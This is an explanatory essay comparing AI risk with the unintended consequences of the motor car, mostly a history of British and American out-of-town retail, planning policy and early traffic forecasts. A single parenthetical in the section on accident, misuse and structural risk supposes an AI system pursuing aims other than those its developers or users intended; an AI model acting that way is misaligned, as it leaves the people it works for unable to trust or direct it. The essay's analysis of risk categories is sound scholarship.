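# AI risk compared with the motor car and other technologies that had unintended consequences

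## What the comparison says and the ideas it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would ordinarily be expected to need human intelligence. Writers who discuss its risks often argue from the history of earlier technologies, and the motor car is a favourite example. People bought cars to travel. As more of them did so, shops moved out of town, roads and houses followed, and daily life changed even for people who had never driven. Hardly any buyer aimed at that. The comparison with AI is mostly about such unintended consequences, meaning effects that the people who acted did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Some writers find the history reassuring because societies did get many of the harms under control. Others read it as a warning, and a third group thinks AI is too unlike anything before it for the history to be much use.

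### Versions of the comparison

The best-known short form of the comparison is the saying that mass car ownership was easy to predict but Walmart, the American chain of discount stores with very large buildings and car parks, was hard to predict. The technology analyst Benedict Evans repeated it in *Cars and second order consequences* in March 2017, as a line already in circulation. Danco (2015), in *Predicting Walmart*, had credited it to the astronomer Carl Sagan without giving a source. The idea is older than either post, and O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, found similar remarks by science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that in 1880 it was easy to predict an automobile but very hard to predict a traffic problem. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how the car would change American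 courtship. Walmart seems to have replaced the traffic jam in later versions.

Evans was writing about electric and self-driving cars, not about AI in general, and he didn't treat the saying as a reason to give up on prediction. He explained stores like Walmart by land costs, transport costs and people's willingness to drive and park, and asked what happens to the stores when those change. He reasoned about petrol stations in the same way. Electric cars don't need them. American stations make their actual money as convenience stores, and well over half of US tobacco sales happen there, many of them on impulse, so closing the stations might cut smoking. A change like this, which comes from people and institutions adapting to a technology and not from its direct use, is a second-order effect. It need not be small. Evans put annual US deaths at about 35,000 from car crashes and 500,000 from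 tobacco, so a 7% fall in smoking deaths would save as many lives as abolishing fatal crashes altogether. (Evans offered this as a place where something might happen, not as a forecast.)

The saying leaves open whether the surprises will be good or bad. Alan Dix had harm in mind in *The Abomination of AI*, a series of posts from March 2026 based on a conference talk. He contrasted cars with a nail, which joins two pieces of wood and has little effect on anything else. After cars arrived, cities acquired road networks, suburbs spread along the roads, and shops and services set up at distances that suit drivers. People without a car then found them harder to reach, so other people's choices left them worse off than before. Dix calls this "car poverty". It is an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it.

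He also described lock-in, where a technology is hard to change because so much else has been built around it. In his view, trains and metros are far easier to automate than cars, yet engineers work on self-driving cars because the roads are already there.

Dix said AI is more like the car than the nail because it will affect everybody, including people who choose not to use it, and is already doing so. He explained how this happened with the car, but at this point in the talk he didn't explain how it happens with AI. He also cited an estimate that 84% of the world's population has no car. That figure doesn't measure car poverty, which can only arise where shops and services have already moved out of walking distance.

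Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2017) worried about AI's effect on its users in *A Simpler World?*, a law-review article published while he was a justice of the Supreme Court of California. Motor transport made people better off, but planners then fitted towns to it so closely that walking, and the exercise it provided, dropped out of ordinary life. Cuéllar thought AI might do something similar to thinking. Software that answers messages, puts the day's tasks in order or helps with a courtship saves time, and relying on it may be sensible each time, but the person gets less practice at using their own judgement. He considered this worse than a loss of skill, because people partly work out what they want by analysing problems and dealing with one another.

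Cuéllar also compared AI with industrial food. Processing made food cheaper and reduced some safety risks, but it also allowed one failure at a large plant to affect many people, and it filled shops with products that satisfy cravings but provide poor nutrition. Governments responded with calorie labels, plant audits, limits on additives and legal liability, and Cuéllar suggested that these were worth studying for AI. He wrote that AI may show even more unplanned behaviour than the food economy, because adaptive systems interact with people and with each other. He used the history mainly as a reason to doubt that lightly regulated markets would correct the problem on their own.

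### Unforeseen, unwanted, and borne by somebody else

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why such effects surprise people in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He identified five sources of unanticipated consequences, and motoring supplies an example of each:

- **Ignorance.** People lack the knowledge they would need, or the causes are too tangled to follow. Heinlein's example of courtship fits here.
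- **Error.** People reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. A highway department that widens a road to end congestion makes this mistake if the extra space attracts extra traffic.
- **Immediate interest.** People want the intended result so much that they don't look past it. Cuéllar mentions parkways that engineers designed only to speed up traffic, with no pavement for anyone on foot.
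- **Basic values.** People act because a principle seems to require it, and don't ask what will follow. A family that moves to a distant suburb for the sake of independence may discover that it can't buy milk without driving.
- **Self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes the behaviour it was about. Drivers hear a warning of a jam on the main road, take another route, and the jam never forms.

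*The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) divides the list differently, with complexity separate from ignorance. More importantly, ignorance is the only item that does much to excuse anyone. The designer of a parkway without pavements had little excuse, because asking pedestrians would have shown how the road would affect them.

Merton's word was "unanticipated". Later social scientists tended to write "unintended" as if it meant the same, and Frank de Zwart objected to this in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015). An effect can be unintended and entirely expected, and treating the two words as synonyms hides such cases. It also lets decision-makers present a harm they knew about and accepted as one that took them by surprise.

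Some of the car's effects were unforeseen, some were foreseen but unintended, and some fit neither description well. According to Heinlein, nobody foresaw that the car would change courtship. Any government that builds a motorway knows that some people will die on it, but does not intend their deaths. The owner of an out-of-town shop, however, meant to draw customers away from the high street, and drivers wanted the lower prices they got there, but the high-street grocer and customers without cars were left worse off.

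It matters which of these cases a writer has in mind, because they call for different remedies. The Walmart saying is about failures of foresight, so better forecasting would be a good answer to it. Whether people really did fail to foresee the shops is a historical question. Dix's car poverty would be just as bad if every planner had predicted it, so better forecasting would do very little for Dix's pedestrian, who needs a bus or a say in where the shops go.

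### How an analogy argues

Anyone who moves from cars to AI is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source case, which is known, resembles a target case in certain respects; the source case has some further feature; so the target case plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Dix's argument fits the form once the missing step is in place:

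| | Source case: the car | Target case: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Many people adopt it because it saves them time and effort | Many people adopt it because it saves them time and effort |
| Link | Shops move to suit drivers, and the ones within walking distance close | Firms and public offices would have to suit AI users and withdraw the older ways of getting served |
| Conclusion | People without a car end up worse off | People who don't use AI end up worse off |

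Counting resemblances doesn't work as a way to judge an argument like this, although John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. For example, swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody concludes that line segments of the same length do too, even though "same colour as" and "same length as" obey the same logical rules.

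A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but it was more likely to support life then because cold is an obstacle to life in both places. Two cases can also be analogous without looking alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, so the physical differences between a chatbot and a car are no objection to Dix's comparison.

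The strength of an analogy depends on the link between the shared features and the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose model the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, requires a clear link in the source case, some reason to think the same link could hold in the target case, and no critical difference that would prevent it. In Dix's argument the link is clear enough for cars, because a grocer that loses most of its customers to a shop on the ring road can't stay open for the few who walk. For AI, the link depends on whether organisations close their counters or phone lines once most people have stopped using them. Cuéllar's argument depends instead on judgement weakening with disuse roughly as fitness does, which is a psychological claim that the history of roads can't settle.

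The Walmart saying has no such link. The fact that one technology surprised people doesn't show that another will, let alone how. The saying can support a weaker conclusion, that a forecast of AI's direct uses probably leaves out much of what matters.

Analogies can also show that an idea is worth testing, which is a more modest use than prediction. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. Cuéllar uses his comparisons in roughly this way. Dix relies more heavily on the analogy in stating flatly that AI is "just such a technology".

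### Accident, misuse and structure

For some years, people who work on AI risk mostly sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident means that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these two categories left out a great deal, including structural risk. Structural risk is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, without any accident or misuse.

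Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the example of the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account of the war's origins, the trains ran as they should have, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged.

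They also offered a test, which is to ask whether the harm would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. The test works well on cars. If a mechanic had repaired the brakes, the crash would not have happened, and that is an accident. If a robber had not driven the getaway car, there would have been no getaway, and that is misuse. But if one shopper had loyally gone on walking to the high street, the grocer would have closed anyway. So nearly everything behind the Walmart saying is structural, and so is car poverty. (Misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims other than those its developers or users intended, falls under accidents in this scheme, and there the car is little help as a source case, because a car has no aims.)

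Some harms are hard to classify as either accident or misuse. A drunk driver doesn't mean to hit anyone, but "accident" seems too kind a word. Commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk, raised the same difficulty for AI and placed negligence somewhere between the two. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied there that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" did suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Applying it to cars could wrongly suggest the same, because particular people approved the roads and the shops. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later set of notes co-written by Jess Whittlestone, accepts that structural risk overlaps with the other categories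 and has vague boundaries.

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that better engineering would not have been enough, because the pressure on the engineers also had to change. Regulators and liability law can change such pressure within a country, if the regulators have the money and the competence, but no authority exists to do so between countries that compete over AI.

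## How the car led to out-of-town shopping

Out-of-town retail means large shops and shopping centres outside town centres, which customers reach mainly by car. Car ownership in Britain rose for half a century, but half of all the country's out-of-town shopping went up in about five years, from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. Richard Caborn, the planning minister, gave that figure in the Commons, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. Caborn was a Labour minister criticising the Conservatives, so he had a reason to pick a striking number. Cars changed little in those five years, but the government had become much more willing to let people build, until it changed its mind in the mid-1990s.

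The car made out-of-town shops possible but doesn't explain them by itself. Retailers, councils and ministers then made a series of choices, several of which they could have made differently.

### Cars, fridges and the weekly shop

The Department for Transport's yearly statistics, *TSGB 2011* (2011), show that only 14% of British households had a car or van in 1951. In 1971, 48% still had no car, according to the department's *NTS 2025* (2026). The share with a car reached 60% in 1981 (Hansard, 2004) and 66% in 1989 (Hansard, 1992), so about a third of households still had none at the height of the building boom. When someone in the other households drove to work, the rest of the family was usually without a car until the evening.

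A retailer who built a store that only drivers could easily reach gave up many customers without cars. Those customers were probably poorer, if the pattern was like that of 2025, when 44% of the poorest fifth of English households had no car, compared with 17% of the richest fifth. Drivers could also carry home far more per visit. Retailers built for them for commercial reasons, and the choice was evidently profitable.

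People who shop once a week also need their food to keep that long. In 1957 an MP, Captain Kerby, told the Chancellor that only about 8% of homes with electricity had a refrigerator. He blamed a 60% purchase tax and a rule that anyone buying on credit had to put down half the price (Hansard, 1957). Lovefood's *Could you live without a fridge?* puts fridge ownership at 33% of households in 1962 and 69% in 1971. For part of that time, fridges spread faster than cars. Between 1964 and 1969, the number of households with a fridge rose from 6.3 million to 11.2 million, while the number with the use of a car rose from 6.4 million to 9.7 million, according to official estimates in Hansard (1970).

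Freezers came later. In *The Home Freezer Comes into Its Own*, a market report for the retail trade, Kemp (1973) expected 11% of homes to have a freezer by the end of that year, and thought that less frequent shopping and new out-of-town superstores would help sales. Owning a freezer presumably also gave families more reason to drive to a big store.

With a car and a fridge, a household could replace several small shopping trips with one large one. The Society Pages, a sociology site, credits the fridge with creating the big weekend grocery trip, and says it also let people waste more food, because they bought more than they ate.

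None of this required the shop to be out of town. Britain's first supermarket opened in the early 1950s in Streatham, a built-up part of south London, and the UK Government (2017) timeline of British food puts fridge ownership in that decade at 8%. The weekly shop also didn't last. *Corporate Convenience Store Development Effects in Small Towns* (2018), a study of five towns in southern England, describes shoppers giving up the single large trip and buying "little and often" from a mixture of places. They kept their cars, and about 75% of households had one in both 2010 and 2025.

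### Cheap land and planning permission

A superstore (a very large supermarket) works best as one big floor with a car park beside it, and a retail park is several such shops around a shared car park. Both use a lot of land. Retailers could afford to offer free parking at the edge of town, but in the centre every parking space took up land that could have been rented to a shop.

In Britain, though, land at the edge of town was cheap largely because nobody was allowed to build shops on it. The Town and Country Planning Act of 1947 transferred the right to develop land from landowners to the state, which then granted or refused permission case by case. *Retail in London* (2006), a working paper from GLA Economics, the economics unit of London's city government, describes how this makes land with permission for shops worth far more than farmland or warehouse land a very short distance away.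 Permission could immediately make a field many times more valuable, so developers had a strong incentive to apply for it. A council or a minister approved every large out-of-town shop in the country.

In the 1980s planning approval became much easier to get. According to GLA Economics, councils and the ministers who decide appeals grew more willing to accept commercial building that promised jobs. Planning still seriously restricted only housing. *Planning for Retail Development*, a critical history of the policy, goes further and says central government encouraged developers to move away from town centres.

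In 1988 the government issued the first version of Planning Policy Guidance note 6 (PPG6), its instructions to councils about shops. Under its test, quoted in the Estates Gazette article *A new regime*, a new development raised serious questions about a town centre's future only if it was "very large, relative to the size of nearby centres", alone or together with others, or if several major ones came in quick succession. An ordinary superstore would usually pass this test. Between 1988 and 1991 developers proposed 46 regional shopping centres in England and Scotland, each of at least 500,000 square feet (about 46,000 square metres).

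The government had done little to find out what effects superstores would have. In 1985 the MP Paddy Ashdown asked whether the environment department had studied how they affected spending and jobs in nearby shops. A junior minister replied that the department had published no studies of large retail developments since 1978, though he said other useful studies existed (Hansard, 1985).

The Conservatives reversed the policy in two steps. In July 1993 they issued a new PPG6 asking councils for a suitable balance between shops in the centre and outside it (Hansard, 1993). The June 1996 version was much stricter. It gave councils a sequential test, under which a developer had to look for a site in the town centre first, then at the edge of the centre, and could propose one further out only if neither would do. Other tests included the effect on existing centres, on car use, and on access by public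 transport (Hansard, 1997). GLA Economics attributes the change to the decline of town centres and to Britain's promises on sustainable development at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit.

Out-of-town building continued for a while because planning permissions last for years. The Independent reported in the mid-1990s that developers already had permission for another 400 superstores, despite the government's pledges. In May 1995 the law lords upheld permission for the Trafford Centre, a vast mall outside Manchester. It opened in 1998, two years after the sequential test came in.

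The best figure for the eventual effect of the policy change comes from a column in the architects' magazine Building Design. The columnist wrote that 86% of new retail space was out of town in 1994, and that 86% was in town by 2001. He was not a neutral source, because his former practice wrote the report that had recommended the change, and GLA Economics still described town-centre development as the less common kind in 2006. But even a swing half as large would be hard to reconcile with the idea that cars alone determined where shops were built. Household car ownership rose from 66% in 1989 to 74% in 2001, so if more cars simply meant more out-of-town shops, the out-of-town share should have kept rising.

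Firms also adapted to the new rules by extending the stores they already had. According to The Grocer's *When out of town development became out of bounds*, applications for extensions soared after 1996, with some stores growing by up to 50%. This gave an advantage to chains that already had out-of-town superstores, because rivals without them struggled to get sites.

### Why American towns went further

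GLA Economics interprets the 1996 policy as partly a deliberate attempt to avoid copying the United States, where governments had mostly reinforced the car's effect on shopping. Suburban zoning codes kept shops out of residential streets and required new stores to provide plenty of parking, so corner shops were often illegal and large stores with car parks became the norm. From 1956 the federal government paid 90% of the cost of the interstate highways, whose junctions made excellent sites for malls. Some local governments also used tax money to attract big retailers. *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (Jia, 2008) mentions these subsidies alongside the public money spent on restoring run-down shopping streets, so taxpayers sometimes funded both the big retailers and the repair of the damage they caused.

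Car makers had long promoted this kind of city. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors sponsored Futurama, a huge model of a future city with strictly zoned districts and suburbs that depended on cars. Resilience's *The long century of the car* (2023), a review of a history by the journalist Tom Standage, treats the exhibit as a decisive moment in public attitudes. It also describes how car companies invented the offence of "jaywalking" and got cities to write it into their by-laws, which moved responsibility for safety from drivers to pedestrians. British planners also favoured urban motorways and started them in every large city in the 1960s, but local opposition stopped most of the schemes after the first few roads.

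Building Design's column counts 413 malls in Britain and 1,800 in the United States. The United States has about five times as many people, so on these numbers Britain has slightly more malls per person. The two countries differ much more in where they put them, since the column places most British malls in towns and all 12 of Atlanta's outside the centre.

Roads and customers don't explain why Walmart in particular succeeded either. Walmart and its rival Kmart both opened their first discount stores in 1962, with access to the same highways. Walmart avoided competition by starting in small southern towns, and from the early 1980s it opened about 140 stores a year. Kmart was far bigger at first, but it spent the late 1980s on a failed move into specialist shops and barely grew in the 1990s. Jia found that grouping stores close together, so that they could share deliveries and advertising,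 helped Walmart's profits a good deal and Kmart's much less. Someone who had predicted the car, the suburb and the giant car park would still have had to guess which company would manage its deliveries best.

### How the shops get further away for people who haven't moved

Planners often estimate where people will shop with a gravity model, which borrows its form from Newton's law: big places attract more, and distant ones attract less. In the version that the American researcher David Huff developed in the early 1960s, each centre has a pull on each shopper. In a common form of it, the pull is the centre's floor space divided by the square of the travel time. A shopper's chance of choosing a centre is its pull divided by the total pull of all the centres within reach. (Researchers used a gravity model in the 1960s to forecast the effects of a proposed shopping centre at Haydock, in north-west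 England.)

Suppose a town centre has 10,000 square metres of shops and is 10 minutes away for everyone. A developer then opens a retail park with 30,000 square metres, which is 10 minutes away by car but 30 by bus. For a bus user, the centre's pull is 10,000 ÷ 10² = 100 and the park's is 30,000 ÷ 30² ≈ 33, so the park gets 33/133, or 25%, of the bus user's shopping. For a driver, the park's pull is 30,000 ÷ 10² = 300, so it gets 300/400, or 75%.

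Now suppose that the town centre loses half its floor space because so many of its customers have gone.

| | Pull of the centre | Pull of the park | Total pull | Park's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus user, before the centre shrinks | 100 | 33 | 133 | 25% |
| Driver, before the centre shrinks | 100 | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Bus user, after the centre shrinks | 50 | 33 | 83 | 40% |
| Driver, after the centre shrinks | 50 | 300 | 350 | 86% |

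The bus user lives in the same house and takes the same buses, but the total pull of the shops within reach has fallen from 133 to 83, a loss of 37.5%. The driver loses 12.5%, and has had the benefit of the park in the meantime. The bus user's loss is an example of the "car poverty" that Alan Dix described. The process also reinforces itself, because both kinds of shopper now do more of their shopping at the park, which weakens the shops left in the centre.

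The same model shows why rising car ownership mattered. In 1951, 14% of British households had a car. If 14% of a town's people drive and everyone spends the same amount, the park takes 32% of the town's trade. By 1989, 66% of households had a car, and at that level the park takes 58%. This overstates the number of drivers, because it counts every member of a car-owning household as one. A town centre could probably survive losing 32% of its trade, but might well not survive losing 58%.

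But the result also depends on the planning decision. Suppose the council refuses permission for the park and the developer puts the same 30,000 square metres in the town centre. Everyone then has 40,000 square metres 10 minutes away, giving a pull of 400. Drivers do as well as they did when the park opened, and bus users do three times better.

That comparison is too favourable to the council because the model leaves out prices, rents, parking charges and traffic jams. Central land costs so much that the developer might build a smaller, more expensive store there, or none at all. The square is also an assumption, and analysts normally adjust it to fit local surveys. Without squaring, the park would take half of the bus user's shopping. The later loss would be 25% instead of 37.5%, but the bus user would still lose twice as much as the driver in percentage terms.

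### What large stores did to existing shops

Some of a new store's sales are trade diversion, meaning spending that moves there from existing shops. The main British attempt to measure it was a 1998 government study by the property consultants CB Hillier Parker. Over more than two years, they surveyed every local planning authority and the leading supermarket chains, and looked closely at nine market towns and district centres. *Impact of large foodstores on market towns* (1999) reports that large food stores at the edge of these centres or outside them had cut the market share of the main food retailers in the centre by 13% to 50%.

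Small centres that depended mostly on food shopping suffered most. The big stores often contained a pharmacy, a post office counter or a dry cleaner, so they competed with other local businesses as well as grocers. The consultants also warned that shops might not fall empty for several years, and that a succession of new stores could do real damage even if each one looked harmless. In Fakenham, a small town in Norfolk, the central food and convenience shops lost 64% of their market share after a Safeway opened in 1994, a figure the local MP, David Prior, quoted in the 1999 debate. It is outside the study's headline range, perhaps because it covers all the convenience shops, not only the main food retailers.

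Results from nine towns can't give a national average, and a shop can lose market share without closing. The "main food retailers" of a market town may well have included a supermarket, in which case some of the lost trade moved from one chain to another. Accounts of the study's traffic findings differ, though neither reports a fall in car use. An MP told the Commons that the study had found an overall increase, according to Hansard (1999), whereas the UK Government's *Government Memorandum to the Environment, Transport and Regional Affairs Committee's Inquiry* (2000) said only that it had found no overall reduction.

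Jia's American study covers far more places, with data on discount stores in 2,065 small and medium-sized counties between 1988 and 1997. The share of those counties with a Walmart rose from 32% to 48% over that period. Walmart chose promising counties, where small shops also do better, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Jia therefore built a model in which the two big chains decide where to open, taking account of each other and their own nearby stores, and small shops then decide whether to stay in business. She estimated that the arrival of one chain store made about half of the discount stores in a county unprofitable, and that Walmart's expansion explained between 37% and 55% of the net fall in the number of small discount stores.

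That last percentage is Walmart's share of a small decline. The average county went from 3.79 small discount stores to 3.46, so Walmart accounts for roughly 250 to 375 stores across all 2,065 counties. The percentage also covers only stores with fewer than 20 employees. For all discount stores other than the two chains' own, the estimate was 34% to 41%. Both figures are for general stores of the same type as Walmart. Jia tried to include other kinds of retailer but found that her model couldn't handle the differences between them, so the figures leave out shops such as butchers and bookshops. When Walmart moved into groceries, it hurt a different set of stores. *Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing*, which uses data from 1994 to 2006, found that the damage fell within two miles of the new store and mostly on branches of larger chains.

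The new stores also led to job losses. Walmart may choose counties with good prospects, which would distort estimates of its effect on employment. To deal with this, Neumark, Zhang and Ciccarella (2005), in *The Effects of Wal-Mart on Local Labor Markets*, used the gradual spread of stores outward from Arkansas, which depended more on distance than on local prospects. They estimated that a Walmart reduced retail employment in its county by 2% to 4%. In the British debate, Prior cited a study of 93 new supermarkets that estimated a net loss of 276 full-time jobs per store.

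Large shops are cheap partly because they need fewer workers for the same sales, and shoppers gained a lot from them. Jia gives an average mark-up of 20.9% at American discount stores, against 27.9% at ordinary department stores. Even Prior, who wanted tighter rules, began his speech by saying that supermarkets offered variety, quality and convenience. Another MP, Tony Colman, who had grown up in the area, complained about the high prices in many of north Norfolk's small-town shops and wanted modest-sized supermarkets to bring them down. About half of a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds in North Walsham favoured a proposed supermarket, because they wanted a wider range of shops and thought it would put the town on the map. The people who drove to the new stores had good reason to, because they got more for their money, and most of them had no practical way of taking the bus user's interests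 into account.

The harm to people without cars may also be narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. Many policymakers have blamed unhealthy eating on "food deserts", the American term for poor neighbourhoods without a good food shop. *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (Allcott, Diamond and colleagues, 2019) tested this by examining what households bought after a supermarket opened nearby, or after they moved to an area where people ate better. Neither made a meaningful difference to the gap in diet between rich and poor. The paper also used a statistical model of grocery demand to estimate what would happen if poor households had the same products at the same prices as rich ones. In the 2018 version, the gap shrank by only 9%, and differences in what people chose to buy accounted for the other 91%.

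This is good evidence against the claim that distant shops are a main cause of poor diets, but it doesn't show that the distance is harmless. In an early version of the research, which the marketing research institute MSI summarised, people who used a new store had mostly switched from another supermarket, and the main benefit to them was a shorter journey. The bus user in the gravity model has a longer journey, which may take up a morning even if it barely changes what they buy.

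### What the town-centre rules cost, and whom they helped

Two economic studies found that the 1996 policy made shops less productive. *Land use regulation and productivity* (Cheshire, Hilber and Kaplanis, 2015) used records for individual stores of one British supermarket chain. It compared English stores from before and after the change with stores in other parts of the United Kingdom, where the rules were different. The policy reduced the output of a typical English store that opened after 1996 by about 32%, because the chain had to build on less productive sites. *Regulating Retail to Town Centres*, a similar study of a large clothing retailer, also found lower productivity, as well as less local competition.

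A loss of 32% is very large, and because margins in the trade are thin, some of it presumably reached customers as higher prices or a poorer choice. But the estimate covers only what the stores produced, and leaves out benefits such as having a shop within walking distance. It also comes from a single chain, which may have been better suited to large suburban sites than most chains.

The evidence that the policy helps the environment is mixed. The 1998 study found that people who used stores in or beside the centre were more likely to combine the trip with other errands, which ought to save some driving. But in an LSE article, Cheshire and his co-authors doubted that this reduced energy use overall. They argued that as more people moved out of the cities, keeping shops in the centre could mean longer drives through worse traffic, and more deliveries by smaller lorries.

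The rules were supposed to help town centres and their small shops. In a three-year study of eight places, including Warminster, University of Southampton researchers found that supermarkets that opened at the edge of a centre after 1996 did not ruin local trade, Retail Week reported. Tesco, which wanted to build such stores, commissioned the study, but the finding is believable given what the 1998 consultants had said about people combining trips.

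The tests covered where a shop would go and how it would affect the centre, but not who ran it, so they did not specifically protect independent shopkeepers. They could keep a superstore off the ring road without stopping a chain from opening a small branch next door to the grocer. Chains later moved into convenience shops, and the study of five southern English towns describes that part of the trade as growing rapidly and changing considerably as they did so.

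Independent grocers and shoppers without cars don't always need the same protection. A small Tesco on the high street may put an independent grocer out of business, but someone who depends on the bus can shop there without travelling to the retail park, and will probably pay less than the grocer charged.

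## How much of this was foreseen

When ministers allowed the superstores to be built in the 1980s, people had been writing about what motor transport would do to towns for more than eighty years. Some of them had got a good deal right, which counts against the saying that Walmart was hard to predict. But a few correct predictions picked out afterwards prove little, because readers at the time couldn't tell which ones to believe.

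### Wells and the hour's journey

In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, the novelist H. G. Wells (1902) predicted motor lorries, motor buses and private cars that could cover 300 miles in a day. He thought horses would get in their way, so companies would build roads for motor vehicles alone, with separate lanes for each direction and bridges where routes met. These roads are close to motorways, though he was much too early in imagining thousands of miles of them in America and Germany by 1910.

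Wells then worked out what this would do to cities. He assumed that people would put up with about an hour's journey to work each way, however they travelled. A city of walkers could then reach about four miles from its centre, and a city with horses six to eight. At 30 miles an hour the limit would be 30 miles, giving the city about 56 times as much land as the walkers' city, because area grows with the square of the distance. He expected speeds to go well beyond that, and thought that by 2000 a Londoner might choose a home almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He also expected doctors, schools and food shops to gather in smaller centres, with restaurants and repair shops along the new roads.

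Wells had previously used a cruder method. London had grown sevenfold in a century, so he assumed it would keep growing at that rate and imagined its people packed into gigantic tenements with moving pavements. He admitted in *Anticipations* that he had published views entirely opposed to his new ones. If London had grown upwards, people could now cite his earlier prediction as evidence of foresight.

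Wells was less accurate about shops, although he knew most of the relevant facts. Half a dozen huge London stores were already supplying the suburbs from their own delivery vans and had overwhelmed the small suburban shopkeeper. Wells thought this was temporary. He expected that within fifty years the Post Office would deliver parcels cheaply within a few hours, the big stores would lose their advantage, and specialist shops would recover. Customers would order by telephone, look the goods over at home and send back what they didn't want, while Regent Street and Broadway stayed crowded with people shopping for pleasure. This describes online shopping better than Walmart. Wells was thinking about how goods would get to customers, and he seems not to have considered that customers would drive out and fetch them.

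### What the planners knew in 1963

Sixty years later, the British government had an easier way to look ahead, because it could study the United States. The planner Colin Buchanan, who was leading a study of urban traffic for the transport minister, spent eight weeks there in the autumn of 1962 (Ward, *Colin Buchanan's American Journey*, 2017). America had 410 vehicles for every 1,000 people, compared with 193 in Britain, according to the Buchanan Report's *The United States* (1963). The introduction by the committee overseeing the study, *The impending motor age* (1963), put North America about a generation ahead and warned readers not to assume that Britain would turn out differently.

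Buchanan's team forecast the number of vehicles by extending past trends and adjusting the results for American experience. The forecasts below come from the Buchanan Report's *Increase in the numbers of vehicles* (1963), and the outcomes from the Department for Transport's later counts.

| Great Britain | Forecast in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in 1970 | 18 million | 15 million |
| Vehicles in 1980 | 27 million | 19 million |
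| Vehicles in 2010 | perhaps 40 million | 34 million |
| Vehicles per 1,000 people in 2010 | 540 | about 560 |

*Increase in traffic* (1963) was very nearly right about the number of vehicles per person. It overestimated the population because it relied on an official projection of 74 million by 2010, when the real figure was about 61 million. It also predicted that the growth in traffic would come much sooner than it did. Most earlier studies had guessed too low, and its team accepted the risk of guessing slightly too high.

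The overseeing committee also foresaw some second-order effects. Once most voters owned cars, it expected governments to be increasingly preoccupied with what car owners wanted. It didn't believe that traffic jams would stop people buying cars. It also expected road deaths, which stood at 6,709 in 1962, to rise with the traffic unless somebody took effective steps. (If the warning itself prompted those steps, it would be a self-defeating prediction in Merton's sense.)

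Buchanan's forecasts have held up better than his remedies. Saumarez Smith, in *Classic Book*, describes the most extreme scheme, which would have rebuilt London's Fitzrovia as layers of decks and walkways among multi-lane motorways. The Building Design columnist credits Buchanan with predicting that cars would clog the cities, but has also claimed that no other report did British cities so much damage.

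The team had evidence that shops could leave city centres but made little use of it. *Central areas* (1963) records that many of central Los Angeles's shops had moved to the suburbs for good. The report's *Conclusions* (1963) called the new suburban centres more efficient and pleasanter than anything in many capital cities, and *Influence of the motor vehicle towards dispersal* (1963) set out the case for scattering shops along main roads. Yet when the team estimated daily shopping trips in Leeds for 2010, in *Shopping journeys* (1963), it assigned 67,000 to the city centre and nearly 48,000 to seven suburban centres, with none to a big store on the ring road.

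The Leeds figures came partly from a planning exercise, so they may show what the team wanted as well as what it expected. Buchanan blamed American sprawl on population growth, weak planning and a mortgage system that favoured detached houses, as well as on cars. He thought Britain's planning system was far more advanced, and his team probably assumed it would hold.

### The mall at Haydock Park

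By June 1963 a developer had applied to build what would have been Britain's first out-of-town mall, at Haydock Park, beside the M6 motorway between Manchester and Liverpool. At over 100,000 square metres, it would have been nearly three times the size of the Bull Ring centre that opened in Birmingham the next year. Lancashire's county council turned it down, and the developer appealed to the minister. The University of Manchester's planning department then assessed the mall's likely effects in two studies, which used mostly the same data but came to opposite conclusions (Evers 2004, *Building for consumption*).

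The first study, published in August 1964, divided the region into catchment areas, each belonging to one centre, and subtracted Haydock's expected sales from their trade. It predicted that the losses would be spread widely and that the towns would absorb them over time. The second study used a gravity model, which allowed for shoppers choosing among competing centres. It put the loss of trade at up to 12% in Manchester and Liverpool, but as much as 34% in St Helens, 41% in Wigan and 46% in Warrington.

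Evers attributes the refusal to the second study. The order of events is a little unclear, because the university's volume, Kantorowich's *Regional shopping centres in North West England* (1966), came out two years after the first study. The forecast can't be checked, because the mall was never built.

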